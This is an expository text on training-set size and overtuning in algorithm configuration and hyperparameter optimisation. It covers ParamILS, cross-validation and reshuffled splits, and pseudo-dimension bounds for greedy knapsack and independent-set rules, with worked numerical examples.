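Ten training instances did well in other scenarios. For CPLEX on the auction problems, they gave the best results for any budget below about 50,000 seconds, by which time the tuner had tried all 1,000 configurations. With larger budgets, 100 instances did better. For Spear on the IBM set, a single instance was best for budgets under 3,000 seconds, and ten were best up to about 70,000, because a small training set left time to try more configurations.

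These results are far better than a worst-case guarantee would suggest. With a captime of 300 seconds, a loss can range from 0 to 3,000 seconds, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound would require about 477,000 instances to estimate the PAR of all 1,000 configurations to within 10 seconds.

### Why the mixture of instances matters more than their number

Instances can differ in how hard they are and in how they rank configurations, and only the second difference makes it hard to choose a configuration. Suppose every runtime is the product of a number for the configuration and a number for the instance. An instance 100,000 times harder than another then slows all configurations by the same factor, so every instance ranks them in the same order. One instance would be enough to find the best configuration, but it would give almost no information about the average runtime.

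The IBM set comes fairly close to this. Its hardest instances took at least 100,000 times as long as its easiest, but the ranking of configurations was largely stable across instances. The main difficulty was that only about half of the instances could help distinguish configurations. On more than 35% of the instances, no configuration finished within the captime, and on another 10% or so, every configuration finished almost instantly.

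The ranking of configurations was also stable on the auction problems, where the configurations differed greatly in quality. The best solved every instance within five seconds, and the worst solved none. When true differences are this large compared with the noise, most of the best configuration's measured lead reflects a real difference in performance.

On ORLIB, the ranking of configurations depended heavily on the instance. The set includes covering, warehouse siting and aircraft landing problems, and a configuration that was fast on one group of instances was often slow on another. Tuning on ten instances favours whichever configurations happen to suit those ten. Spear's rankings on the software verification set were also unstable, but mainly among its poor configurations, and at least one configuration did very well on all the instances. That may be why tuning Spear on that set led to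 overconfidence but not overtuning.

The number of instances needed depends on the mixture of instance types. Suppose configuration A solves 99% of instances in one second but fails on a type that makes up the other 1%, and each failure counts as 3,000 seconds. Configuration B takes five seconds on every instance. A's expected loss is about 31 seconds and B's is 5, but a tuner whose sample includes none of the rare type will choose A.

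| Training instances | Chance of choosing A if the rare type makes up 1% | Chance of choosing A if it makes up 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 70 | 49% | less than 0.1% |
| 300 | 5% | practically zero |

The tuner needs about 3/p instances for a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a type with share p. If the rare type slowed A and B equally, the sample would not need to include it. When the pool has hundreds of configurations, each slow on a different type of instance, the chance of missing at least one of those types is higher than in the table.

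It would therefore help to know, before tuning, how stable the rankings are. Computing the six matrices took about ten months of processor time, which is too much for most users. Hutter and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation. They trained a statistical model on 10,000 runs, which is 0.5% of the auction matrix and 10% of the IBM matrix, and used it to predict the remaining runtimes. The predicted matrices led to nearly the same conclusions about how many instances to use and how long to run them, but were less accurate in other respects. For the auction problems, the model predicted that the worst 60% of configurations would solve no instances, when most of them solved some.

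### More instances or longer runs

Testing one configuration takes at most the number of instances times the captime, the time limit on each run, so a user with a fixed amount of time must choose between more instances and a longer captime. Researchers usually set the captime high enough that few runs reach it, and accept fewer instances. Hutter and colleagues found that more instances with a shorter captime often worked better. With 150 seconds per configuration, Spear on the IBM set did best with 50 instances and a captime of 3 seconds, although many of those instances take far longer to solve. For SATenstein on quasigroup completion, a captime of 0.05 seconds led to nearly the same choice of configuration as 5 seconds, in a hundredth of the time.

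CPLEX on the auction problems was the exception. With 100 seconds to evaluate each configuration, using 20 instances with the full captime of 5 seconds led to a better choice than using 200 instances with half a second. Captimes of 0.5 and 0.05 seconds led the tuner to configurations worse than the default. A short captime changes the loss, because a configuration can then score well by solving easy instances quickly, regardless of how it does on the rest. Adding instances reduces the random error but can't remove this bias. A short captime is safe only if configurations that do well under it also do well under the full captime, which a user can check by running a few of them to the full captime.

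Ranking all the candidates has stricter requirements than picking one. Hutter and colleagues used the results of the ten finalists in the 2007 competition for satisfiability solvers, on 234 industrial instances with a captime of 5,000 seconds. They split the instances into training and test halves and compared every pair of solvers on both. They counted a comparison on the training half as wrong if the two solvers ranked in the opposite order on the test half with the full captime.

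An accurate ranking required long captimes, but about 300 seconds were enough to pick a very good solver. If the organisers had only a tenth of the computing time, they would do better to shorten the captime than to drop instances. The error rates are probably somewhat overestimated, because the reference ranking comes from only 117 instances and is itself uncertain. Two nearly equal solvers can swap places between the halves even if the training comparison was right.

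### Adding instances for configurations that survive

The simulations used the same number of training instances for every configuration. ParamILS, a tuning program that the same three researchers developed with Thomas Stützle, can vary that number during the search. It changes one parameter at a time and keeps each change that helps. When no single change helps, it makes a few random changes and continues from there. It also occasionally restarts from a random configuration.

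The *incumbent* is the configuration that currently looks best. *ParamILS* defines training performance as the incumbent's average runtime over the tuner's runs with it so far. Test performance is the incumbent's average runtime, always with the full captime, on separate instances and random seeds not used in tuning. Training performance can be less reliable than the size of the training set suggests, because the incumbent may have run on only a small part of it.

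The simplest variant, BasicILS, runs every configuration on the same N instances, and the user has to choose N. A small N leads to poor generalisation, and a large one makes the search slow. FocusedILS adds instances as a configuration proves itself. Suppose the incumbent has 20 runs and a new challenger has none:

1. FocusedILS runs the challenger on the first instance and drops it unless it beats the incumbent there.
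2. If the challenger wins, it runs on the second instance, and FocusedILS compares the two averages over both instances. This continues for as long as the challenger stays ahead.
3. If the challenger's average over all 20 runs is at least as good as the incumbent's, the challenger takes over.
4. The new incumbent then gets bonus runs, roughly one for every configuration tried since the last improvement.

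FocusedILS usually rejects bad configurations after only a run or two, while an incumbent that survives a long search builds up many runs and is hard to displace by luck. But it also often rejects good challengers early. If a challenger is better by 0.02 on average and the paired differences are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the delivery firm's example, it will lose on the first instance 42% of the time. It may get another chance, because FocusedILS stores its runs and resumes from them if the search returns to that configuration.

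*ParamILS* includes a proof that FocusedILS finds the best configuration with probability approaching one as the search continues. If the number of configurations is finite, the random restarts ensure that each one eventually gets arbitrarily many runs. The convergence result applies to the population risk only if the tuner can keep drawing new instances. With a fixed training set, FocusedILS converges on the configuration with the lowest empirical risk, and more computing time cannot remove the remaining generalisation gap.

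In *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration*, Eggensperger, Lindauer and Hutter (2017) tuned Saps, a solver for logic formulas, on a single instance, so that only the random seeds differed between training and test. The tuner that used one fixed seed reached the best training score, but its configurations did poorly on 1,000 new seeds. With 10 or 100 fixed seeds, the search was slower but generalised better. A tuner that tested the most promising configurations on more seeds was fast and generalised best.

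*AdaEva* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to heuristics written by language models. It tests each candidate on a few instances and adds more only while the candidate remains competitive. For the same total number of evaluations, this method performed well on held-out instances more consistently than using any fixed number of instances per candidate.

### How large the training set should be

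Eggensperger and colleagues advise users to tune on a relatively large set, typically hundreds to thousands of instances, though they say the number depends on how homogeneous the set is. They consider a set homogeneous if configurations that do well on some of its instances also tend to do well on the others. They write that 50 instances might be enough for a homogeneous set, while a fairly heterogeneous set needs at least 300 and preferably more than 1,000.

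The evidence supports the second version of the advice better than the first. Tuning CPLEX on just ten auction instances produced good configurations. More recently, *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback* (2026) describes tuning SCIP, another integer-programming solver, on 40 generated instances from one family. The chosen setting was a modest change that limited the rounds of one type of cutting plane. It reduced average runtime on 24 new instances by 16%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 26%.

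Hundreds of instances can also be too few. Eggensperger and colleagues compared how random configurations of the solver clasp ranked on training and test instances. On N-Rooks, a family of chessboard puzzles with 484 training instances, the rank correlation was 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings. On LABS, a family of problems about binary sequences, it was only 0.42 among the best fifth of the configurations. Tuning even made clasp slower on the LABS training set, because the tuner switched to new configurations before it had tried them on all the instances. A later attempt with five times the budget slightly improved the training score but not the test score. All the LABS instances come from one family, so a common origin doesn't guarantee that a set is homogeneous.

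*Sampling strategies in automated algorithm configuration* (Anastacio, 2026), the broadest recent test, compares seven tuning programs on 20 combinations of solver and benchmark, with training sets of 50 to 2,000 instances. Configurations that did better in training generally did better in testing too, with correlations from about 0.6 to above 0.9. The one clear case of overtuning occurred when SMAC2, a tuner that predicts runtimes with a statistical model, tuned CPLEX on production-planning problems with only 50 training instances. SMAC2 kept many configurations along the way that looked good only in training, but the typical configuration it finally chose still took 1.24 seconds on new instances, compared with 1.71 for the default.

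The number of training instances did not reliably predict whether tuned configurations would do poorly on new instances. A set of travelling salesman problems also had only 50 training instances but showed no comparable overtuning, even though Anastacio grouped it into nine clusters by measurable features, against three for the production-planning set. Differences in these features need not match differences in how configurations rank. On LABS, with 350 training instances, SMAC2 and irace both chose clasp configurations that were slower on new instances than the default. Overtuning may not be the cause, because the default failed on 23% of the training instances within the captime, and failed runs give a tuner little information.

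For six of the seven tuners, larger training sets correlated moderately with better results. This agrees with the advice, but it is weak evidence that larger sets cause better results, because the comparison covers only ten instance sets, and the two largest, with 2,000 training instances each, are planning problems on which the default never reached the captime. A high number of failures in a set also correlated with worse results, for some tuners more strongly than small set size did.

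A tuner can also make better use of its instances by choosing which ones to run. In another experiment, Anastacio chose instances that were likely to distinguish two configurations in little runtime. Depending on the benchmark, this settled a comparison 5 to 3,000 times faster than drawing instances at random. Adding the method to SMAC nearly doubled the improvement from tuning in two of five scenarios. However, the chosen instances aren't a random sample, so an average over them doesn't estimate the population risk.

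Knowledge of the solver may partly make up for a lack of instances. You, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log-Driven Semantic Tuning for Mixed Integer Programming Solvers*, gave a language model a summary of SCIP's log and let it change a few parameters at a time. Configurations tuned this way on a single instance did better on other instances of the same family than those from conventional tuners. This may be because a change aimed at a visible bottleneck, such as too much time spent on one subroutine, is less likely to depend on a quirk of that instance. The conventional tuners also had only one instance, so the comparison doesn't show that one is as good as fifty.

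If the rankings change too much between instances, no single configuration may be good enough, however large the training set. *BenLOC* (2025), a benchmark for configuring integer-programming solvers, notes that most studies therefore choose a configuration for each instance. Before doing that, the delivery firm could use its training set to check how much the rankings change. It could run 50 random configurations on all 25 days, which takes 1,250 runs, then repeatedly split the days in half and compare the rankings from the two halves. It should look mainly at the better configurations, since a high overall correlation may only reflect that bad configurations are bad everywhere.

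## Machine-learning hyperparameters tuned on a validation set

A machine-learning program learns its model from data, but somebody has to choose certain settings, called *hyperparameters*, before training starts. For a program that builds many decision trees, they include the number of trees and their maximum depth. Practitioners often train a model with each of several hundred sets of hyperparameters, measure each model's error on examples held out of training, and keep the set with the lowest error. This is again empirical risk minimisation. A set of hyperparameters is a configuration, the held-out examples take the place of instances, and the validation error is the empirical risk.

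Suppose the delivery firm wants to predict whether a customer will be home, and has records of 500 past deliveries. It could train each model on 400 of them and validate it on the other 100, a method called *holdout*. If a model is right for 85% of customers, its accuracy on 100 examples has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, which can easily exceed the true difference between two sensible configurations.

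Practitioners may also compare more configurations than they realise. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2024) points out that many people try several ways of preparing the data, such as filling in missing values, without recognising this as tuning.

### Where the correspondence breaks down

The swapping heuristic is fully specified before it is run on any instance, but hyperparameters produce a model only when combined with training data. A configuration can therefore look good because it happened to suit the 400 training examples, and adding validation examples would not correct that.

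Validation also takes examples away from training, and the firm's models tend to get worse with each example removed. When the user of a solver holds back instances, the comparison becomes noisier, but the solver itself gets no worse. *Cross-validation* reduces this problem for the firm. In five-fold cross-validation, the firm divides its records into five groups of 100 and trains five models per configuration, each on four of the groups. It then averages their errors on the groups left out, so every record is used for validation once. However, any two of the five models share 300 of their 400 training examples, and each model's validation examples help to train the other four. The five errors are therefore not independent, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to their average.

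After choosing a configuration, the firm would normally retrain it on all 500 records. The final model is then probably slightly better than the models the firm validated, which offsets part of the winner's bias. Some popular scores also aren't averages over examples. One is the *ROC AUC*, the probability that a model scores a random positive example (a customer who was at home) higher than a random negative one.

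### Definitions of overtuning

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, gave overtuning a formal definition. Let c₁, …, cₜ be the incumbents after each of the first t configurations, where the incumbent is always the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. R is the expected error on new examples of a model trained on the data at hand, and R̂ is the validation error. Then:

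- overtuning is R(cₜ) − min[R(c₁), …, R(cₜ)];
- relative overtuning is overtuning divided by R(c₁) − min[R(c₁), …, R(cₜ)];
- meta-overfitting is R(cₜ) − R̂(cₜ), the generalisation gap of the incumbent;
- test regret is R(cₜ) minus the lowest R among all configurations tried, including those that never became the incumbent.

Suppose the firm tries four configurations in this order:

| Configuration | Validation error | Error on new examples | Becomes the incumbent |
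|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.34 | yes |
| B | 0.25 | 0.26 | yes |
| C | 0.27 | 0.24 | no |
| D | 0.22 | 0.28 | yes |

The firm ends up with D, although it previously had B. Overtuning is 0.28 − 0.26 = 0.02. The switch from A to B had gained 0.08, so relative overtuning is 0.25, meaning that the firm lost a quarter of its gain. Meta-overfitting is 0.06, and test regret is 0.04 because C has the lowest error on new examples. If D's error on new examples were 0.36, relative overtuning would be 1.25, and the firm would have done better to keep A, the first configuration it tried. Schneider and colleagues call relative overtuning above 1 severe.

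Meta-overfitting that is the same for all configurations doesn't affect which one is chosen. Overtuning requires the gap to grow from one incumbent to a later one. The later incumbent's validation error is never higher than the earlier one's, so if it is worse on new examples by some amount, its gap must be larger by at least that amount. In the table, the gap grows from 0.01 for B to 0.06 for D.

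Overtuning alone can't be used to judge which of two tuning methods is better. A tuner that tries only one configuration has no overtuning by definition. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, such a tuner has an error of 0.35, while another tries ten configurations, reaches one with an error of 0.20 and finishes with one at 0.22. The second tuner is clearly preferable, despite its overtuning of 0.02.

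### How common overtuning is

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven published collections of tuning runs that record both validation and test errors: FCNet, LCBench, WDTB, TabZilla, TabRepo, PD1 and the data from an earlier study of reshuffled splits. The runs used random search or a fixed grid of configurations, and ranged from about 29 configurations in TabZilla to 62,208 in FCNet.

About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10%, overtuning was severe, meaning the chosen configuration did worse on new examples than the default or the first one tried. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which no incumbent improved the test score by at least 0.001, because calculating relative overtuning for them would mean dividing by a number close to zero. Some of the excluded runs may also have ended with a configuration worse than the first.

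The amount of overtuning varied a lot between collections. FCNet, which covers one type of neural network on four regression problems, showed almost none. In TabRepo and the reshuffling data, more than half of the runs had some overtuning, and more than 15% had severe overtuning. Measurement noise probably inflates all of these figures somewhat. The definition compares the final incumbent with the earlier one that had the best measured test error, and part of that earlier incumbent's lead is luck, as it is for the winner on a validation set.

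Even severe overtuning can be a small loss in absolute terms if tuning had little to offer. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, give another reason not to exaggerate the problem. They trained 36,000 models and compared normal tuning with tuning directly on the test set, which textbooks forbid. With 30 configurations per run, tuning on the test set inflated the scores, but for 20 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark in their main results, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. The ranking of the models barely changed. This is reassuring for comparisons in which every model gets the same tuning budget, but a model tuned on the test set still has an unfair advantage over one tuned on validation data.

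### Effects of data, metric and search method

To find out what affects overtuning, Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 runs from *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024). Each run tried 500 random configurations on one of ten binary classification problems and tested them on 5,000 separate examples. The table converts the coefficients of their statistical models into ratios. *Log loss* is a score that penalises a model for giving the correct answer a low probability. The elastic net is a linear model, while XGBoost and CatBoost combine many decision trees.

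| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning, if there is any |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples instead of 500 | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| five holdout splits instead of one | × 0.77 | × 0.73 |
| five-fold cross-validation instead of holdout | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times, instead of holdout | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
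| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
| log loss instead of accuracy | × 1.2 | × 0.46 |
| neural network instead of elastic net | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
| XGBoost instead of elastic net | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
| CatBoost instead of elastic net | × 5.0 | × 14.8 |

The learning algorithm had the largest effect, perhaps because the elastic net has fewer hyperparameters to tune. Tuning for accuracy led to overtuning less often than tuning for the other two metrics, but the overtuning was larger when it occurred. Accuracy on 100 validation examples can take only 101 values, so ties are common and the incumbent probably changes less often. The odds of overtuning rose with the length of the search until about three quarters of the budget, then levelled off. The ratios are rough averages, because the models assume that each factor has the same effect regardless of the others.

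The search method also affects overtuning. *Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to propose the next configuration. Compared with random search, two Bayesian optimisation programs, HEBO and SMAC3, raised the odds of overtuning by 9% and 21%, but reduced its relative size by about a quarter. Nagler and colleagues found that both generally chose configurations with better test performance than random search did.

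Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, separated two sources of meta-overfitting. The first, which affects any search, is that the winning configuration is chosen partly by luck. The second, *adaptive overfitting*, arises because Bayesian optimisation learns from validation scores and moves towards regions where those scores are too good. To detect adaptive overfitting, they averaged the gap over all configurations proposed at each step, not just the winners. In random search this average should stay near zero. With Bayesian optimisation and holdout, it rose significantly during the search on 25 of 29 two-class datasets and 16 of 19 multiclass datasets, but on only 3 of 16 regression datasets.

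More validation data reduced the first source more than the second. On a dataset of adults' incomes, the gap of the configuration chosen by Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 times random search's gap with 100 validation examples, and 3.3 times with 5,000. Bayesian optimisation still found better models, so its larger gap is a reason to distrust its validation score but not to avoid the method.

### Cross-validation and reshuffled splits

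Cross-validation reduces noise by using more examples for validation. In the large-sample theory of Nagler and colleagues, the validation error from a 20% holdout has five times the variance of the error from five-fold cross-validation. Using five random holdout splits reduces the ratio to 1.8. A single round of cross-validation already validates on every example, so repeating it should add little in large samples. The further improvement from repetition in the table suggests that, with 500 to 5,000 examples, it still matters which examples end up in each training set.

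Five-fold cross-validation trains five models per configuration, or 25 with five repetitions. Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, tested whether this is worthwhile for medical images. With 100 chest X-rays, five-fold cross-validation reduced the gap between validation and test AUC by 0.116 on average compared with a fixed holdout, and raised the test AUC by 0.051. With 3,000 X-rays, the two improvements were only 0.012 and 0.002. Both methods tried the same number of configurations, so cross-validation used about five times as much computation. With equal computing time, holdout could have tried about five times as many configurations.

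*Reshuffling* draws a new random split for every configuration instead of validating all of them on the same examples, and it needs no extra training. However, it loses most of the benefit of comparing configurations on the same examples. If the losses of two configurations on the same example have a correlation of 0.9, Nagler and colleagues' formulas imply that reshuffling a 20% holdout makes the variance of the measured difference about eight times as large.

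In a search over hundreds of configurations, many may be nearly as good as the best. Similar configurations make similar errors, so a fixed split can make all the good ones look bad together. Reshuffling gives each configuration its own split, so at least one good configuration will probably get a split that makes it look good. However, bad configurations also get more chances to look good. Nagler and colleagues derived a bound on the expected excess risk in which these two effects have opposite signs. Their simulations confirmed that reshuffling helps when the error changes little around the best configuration and the noise is only weakly correlated between configurations. When the noise mostly shifts the errors of all configurations up or down together, a fixed split largely preserves their ranking, and reshuffling makes the best one harder to identify.

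In their experiments with ROC AUC, reshuffled holdout gave about the same final test performance as five-fold cross-validation but required training only a fifth as many models. Reshuffling made little difference to cross-validation, and with log loss on small samples it usually did harm. Schneider and colleagues found that for holdout with ROC AUC, reshuffling cut the odds of overtuning by 23% and test regret by 0.006. Across all metrics and validation methods together, it had no significant effect on test regret.

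Reshuffling also makes the winning score a less reliable forecast, because the errors in the scores are more independent and the winner is more likely to have scored well by luck. In the same holdout setting, reshuffling increased meta-overfitting by 0.055. Buturović found that fixed holdout gave a more accurate forecast than reshuffled holdout in 11 of 12 medical comparisons, with no consistent difference in the final models.

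### Early stopping and a separate final choice

A tuner can also try to avoid overtuning by stopping early. Makarova and colleagues proposed a rule in 2022 that ends Bayesian optimisation once the largest plausible improvement is smaller than the standard deviation of the incumbent's validation error. When Schneider and colleagues added the rule to HEBO with five-fold cross-validation, it cut the odds of overtuning by 42%, but the final configuration was worse on test data nearly as often as it was better. Early stopping saves computing time but may miss a better configuration that a longer search would have found. It also relies on an estimate of the variance of cross-validation, for which no unbiased estimator exists. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), no method needed early stopping, because validation and test results improved together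 over 200 evaluations.

Another option is to search on one set of examples and choose the final configuration on another. Luck during the search then doesn't inflate the finalists' scores on the second set, but fewer examples are left for training. According to Schneider and colleagues, a 2018 thesis by Lévesque tuned support vector machines (a type of classifier) on 118 datasets and found that a separate selection set made the final models worse.

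Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested whether the final choice should be made on separate data, using AI agents that write and improve machine-learning programs. They used 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% for the final choice. Choosing on the last 10% instead of the data that had guided the search made little difference, and test performance kept improving under both methods. When the agents instead scored their own programs on changing splits, their average percentile rank in data-science contests was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. With fixed splits and external scoring, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0. The self-scored runs also had bugs that could produce perfect validation scores, so this result doesn't contradict the case for reshuffling.

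A tuner that uses Bayesian optimisation can choose more cautiously, without giving up any data, by picking the configuration with the lowest error predicted by its statistical model. This smooths out some of the random error in individual measurements. Lévesque found that combining this method with reshuffling could improve generalisation further. The method takes almost no extra computation, but it depends on how well the statistical model fits.

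## Greedy rules with one parameter for knapsack and independent set

Many hyperparameters and solver settings are real numbers, so the number of configurations K is infinite and the finite-class bound does not apply. Gupta and Roughgarden proved that some infinite families of heuristics can still be tuned on a modest number of instances. Their main examples are *greedy* rules, which build a solution one piece at a time and never undo a choice.

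One of them is for the *knapsack problem*. An instance consists of n items, each with a value v and a size s, and a capacity C. The task is to find the most valuable set of items whose total size is at most C. The delivery firm faces this problem when it fills a van with parcels that earn different fees. A greedy rule gives every item a score, goes through the items from the highest score to the lowest, and packs each one that still fits. Scoring by value alone favours big items that use up the space, so a common alternative is value per unit of size. Gupta and Roughgarden study a family that contains both rules, with the score

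v / s^ρ.

The parameter ρ can be any nonnegative number. The rule ranks items by value when ρ = 0 and by value per unit of size when ρ = 1, and a higher ρ penalises size more heavily. A configuration is a value of ρ, and the goal of tuning is to maximise the total value packed.

Another value of ρ can do better than both standard rules. *Learning-to-learn non-convex piecewise-Lipschitz functions* (2021) gives an example with capacity 2, two items of value 0.99 and size 1, and one item of value 1.01 and size 1.01. With ρ = 1, the rule packs the larger item first, which leaves no room for another, so the total value is 1.01. With ρ = 3, it packs the two smaller items, for a total value of 1.98.

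In Gupta and Roughgarden's model, a tuning method succeeds if, for every instance distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a configuration whose expected result is within ε of the best in the family.

### A sample that favours the wrong ρ

Suppose the capacity is 10 and there are two types of instance. Type X has three items, with (value, size) equal to (10, 10), (6, 5) and (5, 5). Type Y has two, (10, 10) and (2, 1). Items i and j change places in the ranking where their scores are equal, which happens at

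ρ = ln(vᵢ/vⱼ) / ln(sᵢ/sⱼ).

On X, the first two items tie at ln(10/6)/ln(10/5) = 0.737. Below that value, the rule packs the big item, which fills the knapsack. Above it, the rule packs the item worth 6 first, the big item no longer fits, and the item worth 5 brings the total to 11. On Y, the tie is at ln 5/ln 10 = 0.699. Above it, the rule packs the item worth 2, which leaves no room for the one worth 10.

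| ρ | Value on X | Value on Y | Expected value if both types are equally likely | Average on nine X and one Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.699 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.699 to 0.737 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 9.2 |
| above 0.737 | 11 | 2 | 6.5 | 10.1 |

If both types are equally likely, a small ρ is best. But on a sample with a share q of type X instances, a large ρ averages 2 + 9q, which exceeds 10 when q is above 8/9. With five training instances, this happens only if all five are of type X, which has probability 1/32. With ten, at least nine must be of type X, which has probability 11/1,024, or about 1%. When this happens, the tuner adopts a rule that averaged at least 10.1 on the sample but will average 6.5 on new instances. With 25 instances, the probability is only about 1 in 100,000.

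### Why a grid gives no guarantee

A tuner could try only the values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to some limit, and apply the finite-class bound to this grid. The bound then limits how much worse the chosen ρ is than the best one on the grid, but a value between two grid points might be far better. Liu and colleagues ruled this out by assuming that similar settings have similar losses. The knapsack rule violates that assumption because its result on Y jumps from 10 down to 2 at ρ = 0.699.

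Gupta and Roughgarden show that a grid can fail badly on a second problem. An *independent set* is a set of vertices with no edges between them, and the task is to find the one with the greatest total weight. The greedy rule scores a vertex of weight w by w/(1 + number of neighbours)^ρ, because choosing a vertex rules out all its neighbours. Roughgarden (2017) reports in *Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* that exponents such as 0.4 and 0.6 did better than 0 or 1 in some real applications.

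For any two numbers r < s between 0 and 1, Gupta and Roughgarden construct a graph on which the rule finds a set of weight 1 if ρ is between r and s, and a set of almost no weight otherwise. Nearly all the weight belongs to a large group of vertices, B. Each vertex in a smaller group, A, is heavier than one in B but has about m times as many neighbours, where m grows with the graph. Each vertex in a third group, C, is lighter and has about 1/m as many neighbours as one in B. If ρ is below r, the rule starts with a vertex from A, which rules out all of B because it is joined to every vertex there. If ρ is above s, the rule starts with C, whose vertices gradually rule out B. It chooses B only if ρ is between r and s. If r and s both lie between two neighbouring grid points, every rule on the grid finds a set of almost no weight.

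A grid does work if nearby settings are sure to give similar results. Gupta and Roughgarden prove this for the step size of *gradient descent*, a method that minimises a function by repeatedly moving downhill. Under certain conditions on the functions, a small enough change in the step size changes the number of steps needed by at most one. However, the grid has to be extremely fine, and the number of training instances needed grows with H³/ε² instead of H²/ε², where H is the maximum number of steps.

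### Shattering and pseudo-dimension

Gupta and Roughgarden analyze the greedy rules without grids, by asking how many different patterns of results the whole family can produce on a set of instances.

Given a threshold for each instance, a configuration's result on an instance is high if it is above that instance's threshold and low otherwise. A family *shatters* a set of s instances if, for some choice of thresholds, its configurations produce all 2^s patterns of high and low results. The *pseudo-dimension* of the family is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters sets of every size.

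The knapsack family doesn't shatter the pair X and Y, because no ρ gives the higher result on both. But it does shatter Y and an instance Z with the same capacity and the items (10, 10), (8, 7), (5, 4) and (5, 4). The thresholds are 5 for Y and 9 for Z.

| ρ | Value on Y | Value on Z |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.626 | 10 (high) | 10 (high) |
| 0.626 to 0.699 | 10 (high) | 8 (low) |
| 0.699 to 0.840 | 2 (low) | 8 (low) |
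| above 0.840 | 2 (low) | 10 (high) |

The pseudo-dimension of the knapsack family is therefore at least 2. Shattering large sets is a problem for tuning because, for any half of a shattered set, some configuration performs well on that half and poorly on the rest. Good results on the half in the sample therefore give little information about the other half.

A list of K configurations can produce at most K patterns, so its pseudo-dimension is at most log₂ K. For infinite families, the pseudo-dimension d takes over the role of ln K. The uniform convergence theorem states that if all results lie between 0 and H and

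m ≥ c · (H/ε)² · (d + ln(1/δ)),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every configuration's average on the m training instances is within ε of its expected result. The constant c is the same for all families and distributions. As in the finite case, the configuration with the best average on the sample is then at most 2ε worse than the best in the family.

### Counting the intervals

To use the theorem, one needs an upper limit on d. Gupta and Roughgarden derive one for any greedy rule whose scores change continuously with a single parameter ρ. They describe the family by two numbers:

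- κ is the largest number of values of ρ at which two objects with different attributes can have the same score;
- β is the largest number of different attributes that a single object can have in the course of a run.

Both are 1 for the knapsack family, because two items tie at no more than one value of ρ and an item's value and size never change. The proof has four steps.

1. Take s instances with n objects each. Over all possible runs, at most snβ combinations of an object and its attributes can occur.
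2. The rule therefore compares at most (snβ)² pairs of such combinations, and the outcome of each comparison changes at most κ times as ρ increases.
3. These changes divide the range of ρ into at most (snβ)²κ + 1 intervals. Within one interval every comparison has the same outcome, so every ρ leads to the same solution on all s instances.
4. Each interval produces only one pattern of high and low results. If the family shatters the s instances, then 2^s ≤ (snβ)²κ + 1.

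Adding one instance doubles the left side of this inequality, while the right side grows only with the square of s. The inequality therefore fails once s is large enough, so the pseudo-dimension is O(log(κβn)).

With 100 items and κ = β = 1, the condition is 2^s ≤ (100s)² + 1. It holds at s = 22, where the two sides are 4,194,304 and 4,840,001, but fails at s = 23, where they are 8,388,608 and 5,290,001. The pseudo-dimension is therefore at most 22. For 1,000 items, it is at most 29.

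The proof counts more comparisons than necessary, because the rule never compares items from different instances. Vitercik (2024), in *Guarantees for algorithm configuration*, counts only pairs within the same instance, which gives s · n(n − 1)/2 + 1 intervals. This lowers the two limits to 16 and 23. A list of 65,536 configurations can also have a pseudo-dimension of 16, so by this measure the infinite family for 100 items is no richer than such a list can be.

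The same argument works whenever the result on each instance is constant between a limited number of breakpoints. A lemma in Balcan's *Data-driven Algorithm Design* (2020) states that a family with one parameter has a pseudo-dimension of O(log N) if each instance has at most N constant pieces. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025) describes a use of this idea for contracts that pay an agent a fixed share of the proceeds. For these contracts, the pseudo-dimension also grows at least as fast as log N, so the bound from the counting argument is tight up to a constant factor.

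A family of algorithms with only one parameter can still have a large pseudo-dimension. Balcan compares two families of clustering methods that repeatedly merge the two closest groups of points. In each family, a single parameter determines how to measure the distance between groups. The first family uses a weighted average of the smallest and largest distances between points of the two groups, and its pseudo-dimension grows with log n for n points. The second uses a power mean of all the distances between points of the two groups, with the exponent as the parameter, and its pseudo-dimension grows with n. Gupta and Roughgarden describe a set of functions on which the family of gradient descent algorithms with all possible step sizes has an infinite pseudo-dimension.

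### Finding the best ρ exactly

An infinite family might seem impossible to search completely, but the intervals make it possible. Vitercik sets out the method in three steps for the independent-set rule, and it works in the same way for knapsack:

1. Calculate every value of ρ at which two items of the same training instance tie.
2. Sort these breakpoints, take one ρ from each interval between them, and calculate its average result on the sample.
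3. Return the ρ with the highest average.

With 25 training instances of 100 items each, there are at most 123,750 breakpoints. Each one changes the ranking on a single instance, so the results on the other 24 stay the same. The tuner therefore needs at most 4,951 runs per instance, or about 124,000 in all, and each run only sorts and packs 100 items. *Semi-bandit Optimization in the Dispersed Setting* (2019) shows that a single run of the knapsack rule can also give information about values of ρ other than the one tried.

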